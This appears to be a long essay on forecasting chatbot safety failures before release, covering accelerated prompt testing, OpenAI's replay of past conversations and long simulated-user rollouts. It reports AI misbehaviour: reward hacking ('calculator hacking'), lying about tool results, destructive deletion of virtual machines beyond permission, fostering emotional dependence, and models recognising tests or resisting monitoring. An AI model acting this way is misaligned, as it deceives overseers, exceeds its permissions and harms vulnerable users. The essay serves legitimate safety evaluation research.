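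In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used records of ordinary driving to train the simulated drivers around a test car to choose dangerous manoeuvres. Dangerous moments are rare even in training, so the researchers removed the uneventful stretches and joined the critical moments together. They reported that their method evaluated a car 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as natural driving would, without biasing the safety estimate. They also tested the method outside pure simulation by driving a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated vehicles added to its surroundings.

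The weighting corrects for how often the simulated drivers behave dangerously, but not for errors in simulating the consequences, such as how a camera performs in glare or how a car brakes on a wet road. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 comparison by Fremont and others, in which 62.5% of the tests that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The false alarms waste time, but engineers can easily discover them by repeating the tests with a real car. The 6.7% of apparently safe tests that were unsafe on the track are more worrying, because a forecast from simulation alone would count them as successes.

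### The same prompt a hundred times

Testing a language model many times costs far less than driving a car. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) argues that safety benchmarks usually try each prompt only once or a few times, so they can miss intermittent failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt 2% of the time, three attempts have about a 6% chance of catching it, while a hundred have an 87% chance.

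Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B with about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, including fraud, weapons and privacy violations. A shallow test used three responses per prompt. A deeper test varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and used 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled the responses.

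In the shallow test, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma looked almost equally safe, with scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. In the deeper test at temperature 0, their failure rates differed widely, and the size of the gap depended on what counted as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
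| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

The number of responses probably doesn't fully explain this difference, which Broadwater takes as evidence that shallow testing understates risk. Taking more samples makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. Under Broadwater's scoring, where a response without an explicit refusal earns half a point, Gemma's rates in the deep test correspond to a score of about 0.88. Three responses to each of the same 90 prompts should have given roughly the same score, and the shallow test's 0.978 is too far from it for chance to be a likely explanation. Something else, perhaps the judging, seems to have differed between the two tests. There is still good reason to repeat prompts to find intermittent failures, but this comparison is weak evidence of how much shallow benchmarks miss.

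Temperature was also an unreliable stress for forecasting lifetimes, because raising it sometimes reduced failures. In a preliminary test of Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. In the main test, the rate changed little for three of the models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS-20B as the temperature rose.

Broadwater estimates failures at scale by multiplying the failure rates by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This estimate would be right for a service whose users sent only prompts like those 90. If one query in 1,000 were like them, the figure would be about 20 per 100,000, plus any failures on ordinary queries. Importance sampling would correct for this, but it requires knowing how often users really send such prompts.

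The method is called "accelerated" because it gathers evidence faster. Broadwater doesn't assume that models wear out. Each call starts afresh, so earlier responses don't affect later ones. Broadwater acknowledges that the method leaves out long-term drift, agents' memory and changes in users. It can reveal rare failures, but not ones that need a long conversation to develop.

### Turns until the first wrong answer

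Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, used survival analysis, the statistics of lifetimes, to study how long a model sticks to a correct answer under pressure over the course of a conversation. They gave nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects and kept the conversations in which the first answer was right. Up to eight scripted follow-ups then challenged the answer, for instance by claiming expertise, appealing to emotion or being rude. A conversation's lifetime was the number of follow-ups until the first wrong answer. The data covered 36,951 turns.

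One of their models has the same form as the models engineers use for hardware, in which conditions lengthen or shorten the time to failure. Abrupt changes of meaning from one prompt to the next shortened that time sharply. For GPT-4o, they cut it to an estimated 0.15 or so of the original, which in hardware testing is an acceleration factor of nearly 7. This result is the closest these studies come to a measured law relating the difficulty of a conversation to the time before a model fails.

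A second result may have cause and effect reversed. More total change over a conversation seemed to make it last 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, and Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt to a gradually shifting discussion. But the total grows with every turn, so it may be high because the conversation lasted long. Another comparison in the paper points in the opposite direction. The quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change lasted a median of 4.2 turns, against 7.8 or more for the low-risk group.

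In a retrospective test on 140 conversations, the model gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, typically two turns ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the others. A developer could use such a warning to make the system more careful or to bring in a person.

These lifetimes end at eight turns, and every challenge comes from one family of scripts. Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, by contrast, ran to more than a million words. The acceleration factor from the short conversations may not hold at the hundredth turn, and answering an exam question wrongly is a different kind of failure from encouraging a delusion.

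### From harder conversations to equivalent weeks

Accelerated testing carries over well to language models when a single message or short task can trigger the failure, the tester knows how often such messages or tasks occur in real use, and the trials are independent. A developer who knew that one request in 10,000 was a disguised attempt to get dangerous medical advice could test thousands of these requests in an afternoon and weight the results by that frequency, as in the calculation for a car that meets a dangerous junction.

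Even here, testers need to check whether failures are independent. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception system in which an error in one module made errors in others more likely, and models that left out this dependence fitted worse. They also cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If one such agent checks another, multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look safer than it is.

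Weighting becomes less reliable in long conversations, because a conversation's weight is the product of the ratios of real to test frequency at every turn. If a simulated user makes the moves in one conversation 1.2 times as often as real users do at each turn, the weight after 50 turns is 1/1.2^50, or about 1 in 9,100. Other conversations will have very large weights, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues could concentrate on critical moments because distance and speed show when two cars are close to a collision. Conversations have no equally clear measure of danger, and the critical turn may look harmless at the time.

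Suppose ordinary users challenge a chatbot once in ten turns and a simulated user does so every turn. The simulated test runs ten times as fast only if a challenge has the same effect right after another challenge as it does after nine friendly turns. Hardware engineers call the corresponding assumption reciprocity, and check it by running the product at more than one rate. Even if the assumption held for the chatbot, the result would be in turns, and converting turns into weeks would require knowing how often people come back and how they change in between.

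No established formula converts testing with harsher prompts or more insistent users into an equivalent number of weeks of ordinary use. The web server experiment came close to the right answer because leaked memory can be measured and has a limit, but nobody has found a comparable quantity for a conversation that is slowly going wrong. To look for one, researchers would need tests at several levels of pressure and records of failures in normal use that show how much each person had used the system. Pan and colleagues report that no public collection of such records exists for agents. Without this evidence, researchers can't tell whether a fault that appears after ten turns of hard pushing would take an ordinary user a week or a year to reach, or would never appear.

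## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A company that already runs a popular chatbot can test a new model on records of ordinary use. This partly avoids the conversion problem, because the company doesn't have to test the model under unusual pressure and then estimate how it would behave in ordinary use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, published in June 2026, takes this approach and is the best-measured attempt so far to forecast a model's behaviour before release.

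### From old conversations to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a five-step method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. OpenAI samples user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and cuts each conversation off after the sampled message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. A judge model with fixed instructions labels every reply for each listed kind, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, OpenAI runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

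Let *D*_old(*h*) be the frequency of a conversation opening *h* in the old model's traffic, *D*_new(*h*) its frequency once the new model is in use, and *f*(*h*) the chance that the new model answers it badly. Then

forecast rate = Σ *D*_old(*h*) *f*(*h*)

actual rate = Σ *D*_new(*h*) *f*(*h*)

The two rates agree if people start conversations with the new model in much the same way as they did with the old one, and if the model behaves in the test as it does in the live product. The tester doesn't have to estimate an acceleration factor. The tester also doesn't have to know which situations are dangerous, as importance sampling requires, because dangerous situations turn up in the sample about as often as they do in real use.

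### The test on GPT-5.4

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying details and left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation.

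For the main test, they forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour by having it respond to the openings of GPT-5.2 conversations from December and January. They compared the forecasts with about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March, one to three weeks after release. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

The study compared its forecasts with two baselines. The first came from the difficult prompts OpenAI uses in its system cards, which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The second assumed that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

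OpenAI filed its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, on 6 March. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed its final forecasts on 20 April, a day before it first looked at the outcomes.

### What the forecasts got right

Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did in 7. This gap probably overstates the simulation's advantage, because three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where no model failed on any prompt and the researchers counted the tie as wrong. Excluding extremist content, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 changes come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, although the simulation got all four right.

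A developer also can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it makes sense to sort the cases by predicted change instead. Among the rates the paper lists for forbidden content, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases. The direction was right in 10 of them, and the actual change was that large in 7. A large predicted change is therefore a useful but fallible warning.

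Across all three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to get here because the rates range from about 1 to several hundred per 100,000 replies, and faults that are common in one model tend to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

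The actual numbers are more informative than the correlation. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
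| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's clearest success is its forecast of how often the model would lie about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. The rate tripled, and the simulation predicted it to within 5%, although nothing in the old rate indicated a rise.

### What they got wrong

Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. If a forecast gives a fault probability *p*, and the fault occurs in *K* of *N* replies, the penalty is

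−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average penalty was slightly higher (*p* = 0.66). Common faults dominate this average. The simulation's bad forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled out its good one for lying about tools, and without fabricated facts it would have had the lower average. The result gives no support to the study's central hypothesis, but it depends too heavily on one fault to show that the method is useless.

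After seeing the outcomes, the researchers also corrected two errors, which changed the results. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. The other error had weakened the difficult-prompt forecasts. After both corrections, the simulation's forecasts were still better than the difficult-prompt forecasts (*p* = 0.047), but the paper warns against treating this as confirmed. The simulation's original forecasts, filed before release, were not clearly better than either alternative.

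The simulation's estimates were closer to the actual rates than an assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9, since assuming no change is already fairly accurate when rates change little.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The researchers later found the behaviour by running their audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so the audit would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in the traffic they studied. They call the detection limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

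The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. Anyone relying on it would have concluded that the problem had nearly gone away, when its frequency was about to triple. The audit can evidently find a fault even if the same simulation later gives a badly wrong estimate of how often it occurs.

An audit of the real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers calculate that this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. A fault at that rate would appear an average of 20 times in 700,000 replies, and the chance of it appearing fewer than 10 times is only 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least 10 times, and one success with calculator hacking isn't enough to show that.

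OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives 1 in 200,000 messages as the lowest failure rate its simulation can detect. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one failure on average, and none about 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would almost certainly go unseen. The researchers suggest looking for such failures with a form of importance sampling.

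### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real traffic. If the test environment were perfect, this would reproduce the actual rates, so any gap must come from the environment. They then compared these results with GPT-5.4's answers to the older openings. There the model and the environment stay the same, and only the conversations differ. The two errors multiply:

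forecast / actual = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / actual rate)

They can also cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging, because a company can repair its software more easily than it can predict what people will talk about. However, the comparison covers less than four months, from the earliest GPT-5.2 conversations to the last GPT-5.4 ones. It also can't reveal the judge's errors. If the judge misses a fault in both the simulation and real traffic,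 the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

Failure rates also change while a model is in use. The researchers found that weekly rates within a release typically varied more than rates differed between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI's updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation, and chance probably explains some too. The GPT-5 sample averages about 14,000 conversations a week, so a fault with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average. Even so, a rate measured over two weeks in March may not describe the same model in May. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from a longer period.

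### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

Replays have an advantage over most tests because they look like real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 partly by showing whole conversations to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each was a test. The copy labeled 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of ordinary evaluations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

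The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. They found them in 0.007% of replays and 0.018% of real conversations, but in as many as 27% of conversations in one group of alignment tests. Reasoning about oversight in general was similarly rare in replays and real use.

These figures come from GPT-5.2 answering its own conversations. In a forecast, the new model reads earlier replies by a different model, which might help it recognise the replay. The figures are also averages over ordinary traffic, so they would hardly change if a model recognised replays only in the rare conversations where it has a reason to behave differently when watched.

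### Simulating a coding agent's tools

Replay is harder when a model acts as well as talks. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files or sending requests over a network. The files have usually changed since the original task, and giving an unreleased model live access could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks its employees had given to Codex. The simulating model had the original task record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw the real and simulated versions side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't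 tell them apart.

The more direct check is to compare the simulation's failure rates with known ones. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, OpenAI described the rates of misaligned behaviour as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation is probably least reliable when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the original record then contains little evidence of what the tools would have returned. This is most likely to happen when the new model's abilities have changed a lot.

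### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't use OpenAI's private logs, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They drew 100,000 conversations and had the newer models write the last reply. The forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a given fault, and they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

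*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examined this more closely with five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65. The replays reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a similar rate to real use, although the models in the original conversations had never shown it. This is good evidence that old conversations can reveal a new model's faults. For everyday chat, two or three years of change in how people use these systems seem to matter less than one might expect.

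WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to agents and tools as for the other faults. It also contains little extended use, so anyone looking for failures that develop over weeks would find almost nothing to replay. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Models from several companies ranked in nearly the same order on WildChat as on Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that probe for serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Brief everyday chats may indicate serious risks, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. The second explanation seems more likely, since a third of the WildChat judge's material is unlikely to contain all the deception and sabotage that Petri tests for.

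### Later use

OpenAI was using replay before it published the full study. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), it called the method "still experimental" and warned of significant biases. It suggested, for example, that removing personal details from conversations to protect privacy may have led the judge to see fabricated facts where there were none.

The same card reports replays of employees' coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4. Nearly all the extra cases were minor, and OpenAI took the results as further evidence that severe misalignment was unlikely. In *GPT 5.5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the increase might come from the model's greater readiness to act, but he still considered it backsliding. Neither disputes the numbers. After a replay has estimated how often a fault will occur, people still have to decide how much of it is acceptable.

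OpenAI had more confidence in the method by July, when it published the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that the new model would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more forbidden sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one so that some of the simulation's errors would cancel out. When it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

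The earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts never got a fair check, because OpenAI had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Forecasts can't build up a track record if the method keeps changing before anyone can score them. The harassment forecast fell from about 56 violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Yet the July comparison found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the drop must have come from changes in the measurement.

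The coding forecast was more accurate. Replays suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when employees used the model. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others. The match between the forecast and real use is a little less impressive because some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of a nearly finished version of the same model.

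Future forecasts may be harder to grade. The judge reads the model's reasoning to detect several kinds of dishonesty, and OpenAI reports in its system card that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge may therefore miss more deception in both the simulation and real use.

### What replay compresses

GPT-5.2's conversations took about seven weeks to accumulate, but a new model can answer them as fast as OpenAI's computers allow. Replay can also start a model deep in a long conversation. For example, with Allan Brooks's permission, OpenAI could give a new model the first two weeks of his exchange with ChatGPT and see whether it would challenge his belief in the formula.

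But the old model wrote half of that conversation. If the new model is less flattering, the test starts it partway through a user's delusion that it might never have encouraged. A more flattering model may draw people into conversations that don't appear in the old traffic. The new model helps determine *D*_new, the mix of openings it will face, and replaying *D*_old can't reproduce that influence.

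Users can't react to the new model either, because the test ends after one reply. The researchers acknowledge that replay may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. They say simulating more turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they don't report how many turns they tried or how they produced the user's messages.

This null result is easy to overinterpret. The judge labels only the last reply, where it can spot most of the listed faults, such as harassment or an invented search result. Simulating extra turns would improve the estimate only if it changed how often the model reached situations that trigger those faults. The result therefore suggests that the openings of old conversations give enough context for faults of this kind. It would probably have been the same even if the new model gradually made people dependent on it, because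 the measurement doesn't track anyone over time.

OpenAI's research has found faults that can be hard to see in a single reply. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used judge models to look for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became clear only when the user ran it and lost their data. In another, it ended eight messages in a row by offering further help instead of giving it. Each offer was harmless, but the repetition annoyed the user, who asked it to stop. A replay that ends before the user's response would leave out the evidence of the data loss, and a judge that reads only the last reply could easily miss the repeated offers.

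Emotional reliance is the listed fault closest to the slow harms that worry clinicians. It covers replies that encourage harmful dependence or try to make the relationship with the user exclusive. The simulation forecast that the rate of such replies would fall slightly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose about two and a half times. Missing user reactions could have caused the error, but so could the flaws in the test environment, and the published figures aren't enough to identify the cause. Even an accurate forecast wouldn't have shown how many people became dependent, because it would have counted only replies that encourage dependence.

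The check after release also ended too early to catch slow effects of the new model, such as a change in users that took two months, because it stopped three weeks after GPT-5.4 came out. The replayed conversations do contain traces of slow change, because many of the people in them had been using earlier versions of ChatGPT for months or years. The openings reflect their habits, their trust and their ways of getting round safeguards. Replay reuses this history with an older model rather than producing new history faster, which is why it works best when the new model resembles its predecessor. A company launching its first companion chatbot would have no such history to reuse, and the researchers warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

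For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI also runs separate tests in which a simulated user keeps responding to the model.

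## Simulated users in long synthetic conversations

Unlike replay, a long rollout can show a conversation going wrong gradually, because the simulated user keeps replying for as many turns as the tester wants.

Long simulated conversations should catch a fault that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, after several cases in which people had used ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI said that its safeguards work better in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was also looking for ways to make the model respond safely across conversations, so that someone who mentioned suicide in one chat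 would get an appropriate response in the next.

The company wrote that it had learned this over time, presumably from use after release. But the fault is in how the model responds to a long text, so a developer could in principle find it with a rollout before anyone outside the company uses the model.

### Failures that appear after many turns

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model played the user for up to 101 turns. Nearly all the assistant's replies were safe in the opening turns, but only about 45% were safe by turn 11, so a test that stopped after a few turns would have made the assistant look much safer. For GPT-OSS-20B on one of the starting prompts, the share of safe replies fell from 46% at the end of the shorter conversations to 28% in the longer ones.

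After turn 30 or 40, about half or more of the simulated user's messages were safe for much of the remaining conversation, but the assistant's share of safe replies stayed lower and fell again near the end. If replies got worse only because the user's latest message asked for something worse, safer messages should have brought safer replies. The researchers think the earlier conversation plays a part, though they don't claim it is the only cause.

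Some failures appear after a single follow-up question. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 for the first reply to 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. Short conversations can catch such failures, and are cheaper to run and easier to check than long ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the company's later card for GPT-5.6 both list mental health tests with simulated users. These adversarial users try to draw out bad replies, so the tests are better suited to finding faults than to measuring how common they are.

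OpenAI has also reported progress on the original problem. An updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer and harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. That figure means little unless we know how long the conversations were and what the users in them did. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further updates to help the model notice risk that emerges over time.

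### Experiments that would be wrong or impossible with people

Researchers can't ethically give a six-year-old or a suicidal adult a month with a chatbot they suspect is harmful. This is one reason *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated children, teenagers and young adults instead of real ones.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, also avoided putting vulnerable people at risk. They tested Replika, a companion app with about 542,000 monthly users, using nine personas. Eight were men and women with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online community of men who resent not having a sexual partner. The researchers still had to read the conversations, so they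 held regular check-ins and could take breaks from the most distressing material.

The judge model rated 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders talked about making up for what they had eaten, but was zero in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts. About 91% of all replies supported or mirrored what the persona had said. That is usually fine in small talk, but when a persona said it planned to do something risky, 72% of the supportive replies were harmful. One reply told a depressed persona who was withdrawing from other people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." The overall rate of harmful replies on Character.ai, another companion app, was 35.7%.

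Juneja and Lomidze observed what the two apps wrote to users who steered the conversation towards danger. They did not observe anyone becoming more isolated or eating less, but inferred those risks from what is known about the conditions.

Simulation also lets researchers give every model the same users. People who choose Grok probably differ from people who choose Claude, so if one group came to more harm, the users might be the cause rather than the chatbot. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 psychiatric profiles with each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A judge model produced more than 90,000 ratings of individual turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores for concerning behaviour and Grok 4 the highest. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did markedly worse with users in a manic state, which was not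 true of the other models to the same extent.

Simulated users are identical only at the start of a conversation. Once two chatbots give different answers, the simulated user responds to each answer and the conversations diverge. Repeating each pairing of user and chatbot averages out some of this variation.

The same design can compare safeguards. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran each of nine personas through three 12-turn conversations. The chatbot received periodic prompts to bring it back to reality in one, a single safety instruction in another, and neither in the third. Two judge models scored how far the chatbot endorsed unsupported beliefs, on a scale from −1 to 4. Periodic prompts lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. The researchers found no difference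 between periodic prompts and the single instruction.

Nine personas is a small sample, but each serves as its own control. If the prompts had no effect, each persona's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative, giving 2⁹ = 512 equally likely combinations of signs. Only 4 of them produce an average difference at least as large as the one observed, so *p* = 4/512, or about 0.008.

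The judging was not completely blind. Liu and colleagues had removed the prompts from the transcripts, but a statistical test still correctly identified the chatbot's treatment from its style in 15 of the 27 cases, compared with 9 expected by chance. The judges may have picked up the same clues. The pilot measured what a chatbot endorsed, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that a real person's beliefs would have changed.

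These four studies cover very different lengths of conversation:

| Study | Simulated users | Systems compared | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 30 profiles | 9 chatbots | 10 turns |
| Liu and colleagues | 9 personas | 3 safeguard conditions | 12 turns |
| Juneja and Lomidze | 9 personas | Replika, then Character.ai | 15 turns per scenario |
| Shen and colleagues | 72 personas | 6 models | 210 turns over 30 simulated days |

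Most of these conversations are short. Each persona in the Replika study exchanged only about 13,000 words with the app across all its scenarios, a little over 1% of the length of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT. Only Shen and colleagues simulated anything close to a month.

### How to build a month of conversation

A long rollout needs a persona, an opening situation, a way of generating turns, a memory, a rule for changing the simulated person, a clock and a judge. Some of these parts reproduce what a month of use would produce, while others only mark time as having passed.

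Weilnhammer and colleagues built each simulated user's persona from one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky action. One set of instructions describes a lonely, depressed user who gradually tries to make the AI their main emotional support, and adds that the goal is to see whether the AI allows it. Juneja and Lomidze had three language models draft descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose among them. The simulated users then filled in standard questionnaires for their conditions, and all scored in the severe or clinical range. These scores show that the model could follow its description, but they probably reveal little about how people with these conditions talk to a chatbot. A persona may include years of history, but that history is stated in the description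 rather than simulated.

**Opening situation.** Dangerous subjects may never come up on their own, so Juneja and Lomidze wrote 25 scenarios to introduce them. Companion apps often treat new accounts differently, so each persona first spent about 40 exchanges getting to know Replika. Shen and colleagues automated the choice of situation. For each simulated day, a language model invents three possible events to stand in for life outside the chat. It draws on a library of everyday scenes and scenes designed to expose a fault. The program then picks one event by simulating a noisy race between them. Half the time, the race favours events that suit the character's current mood; otherwise, the odds are random.

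A rollout represents long use most faithfully in its turns. The simulated user writes a message, the chatbot answers, and both texts become part of the conversation. At turn 100, the chatbot has 99 earlier exchanges to deal with, and the text is the same whether it took an hour or a month to write.

Testers can also check the simulated user during the conversation. In the Replika study, a second model scored each draft message from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the persona, the scenario and the recent conversation. If the score was below 0.8, the simulator tried again, up to three times in all. *CompanionSim* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which one model writes both sides of conversations lasting four, six or eight turns. This produces a systematic set of examples, but it doesn't show how a separate chatbot would respond.

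At the end of each simulated day, Shen and colleagues have a model condense the conversation into a short factual note. The next day, the program retrieves the three most relevant notes and gives them to the simulated user and the chatbot. Real products also keep notes between sessions, so the simulation roughly reproduces this part of a month's use. But on day 30 the chatbot has only three notes and a conversation of at most seven turns. The test could reveal that a chatbot fails to connect one session with another, but it is poorly suited to finding safeguards that weaken within one very long conversation. OpenAI's statement covers both problems, which need different rollouts to test.

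**Mental state.** Shen and colleagues also give each simulated person a set of numbers between 0 and 1 for traits such as separation anxiety and craving for attachment. After each day, a language model reads the conversation and proposes a change to each number:

new state = old state + change, where the change is between −0.2 and 0.2

The program keeps the result between 0 and 1. Another model turns the numbers into a first-person monologue of thoughts and fears, which guides what the simulated person says the next day. A limit on daily change prevents sudden jumps, but separation anxiety can still rise from nothing to its maximum in five simulated days. This rise is an assumption of the simulation, because it depends on a language model's estimate of what is plausible and on a limit the researchers chose.

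The program starts the next simulated day as soon as it has updated the simulated user's mental state, so no real days pass in between. The formula for the mental state contains no measure of time, so the same 30 steps would represent seven months if each were labeled a week instead of a day. Shen and colleagues' 12,960 simulated person-days add up to about 35 years, but the chatbots took part in at most about 91,000 turns of conversation.

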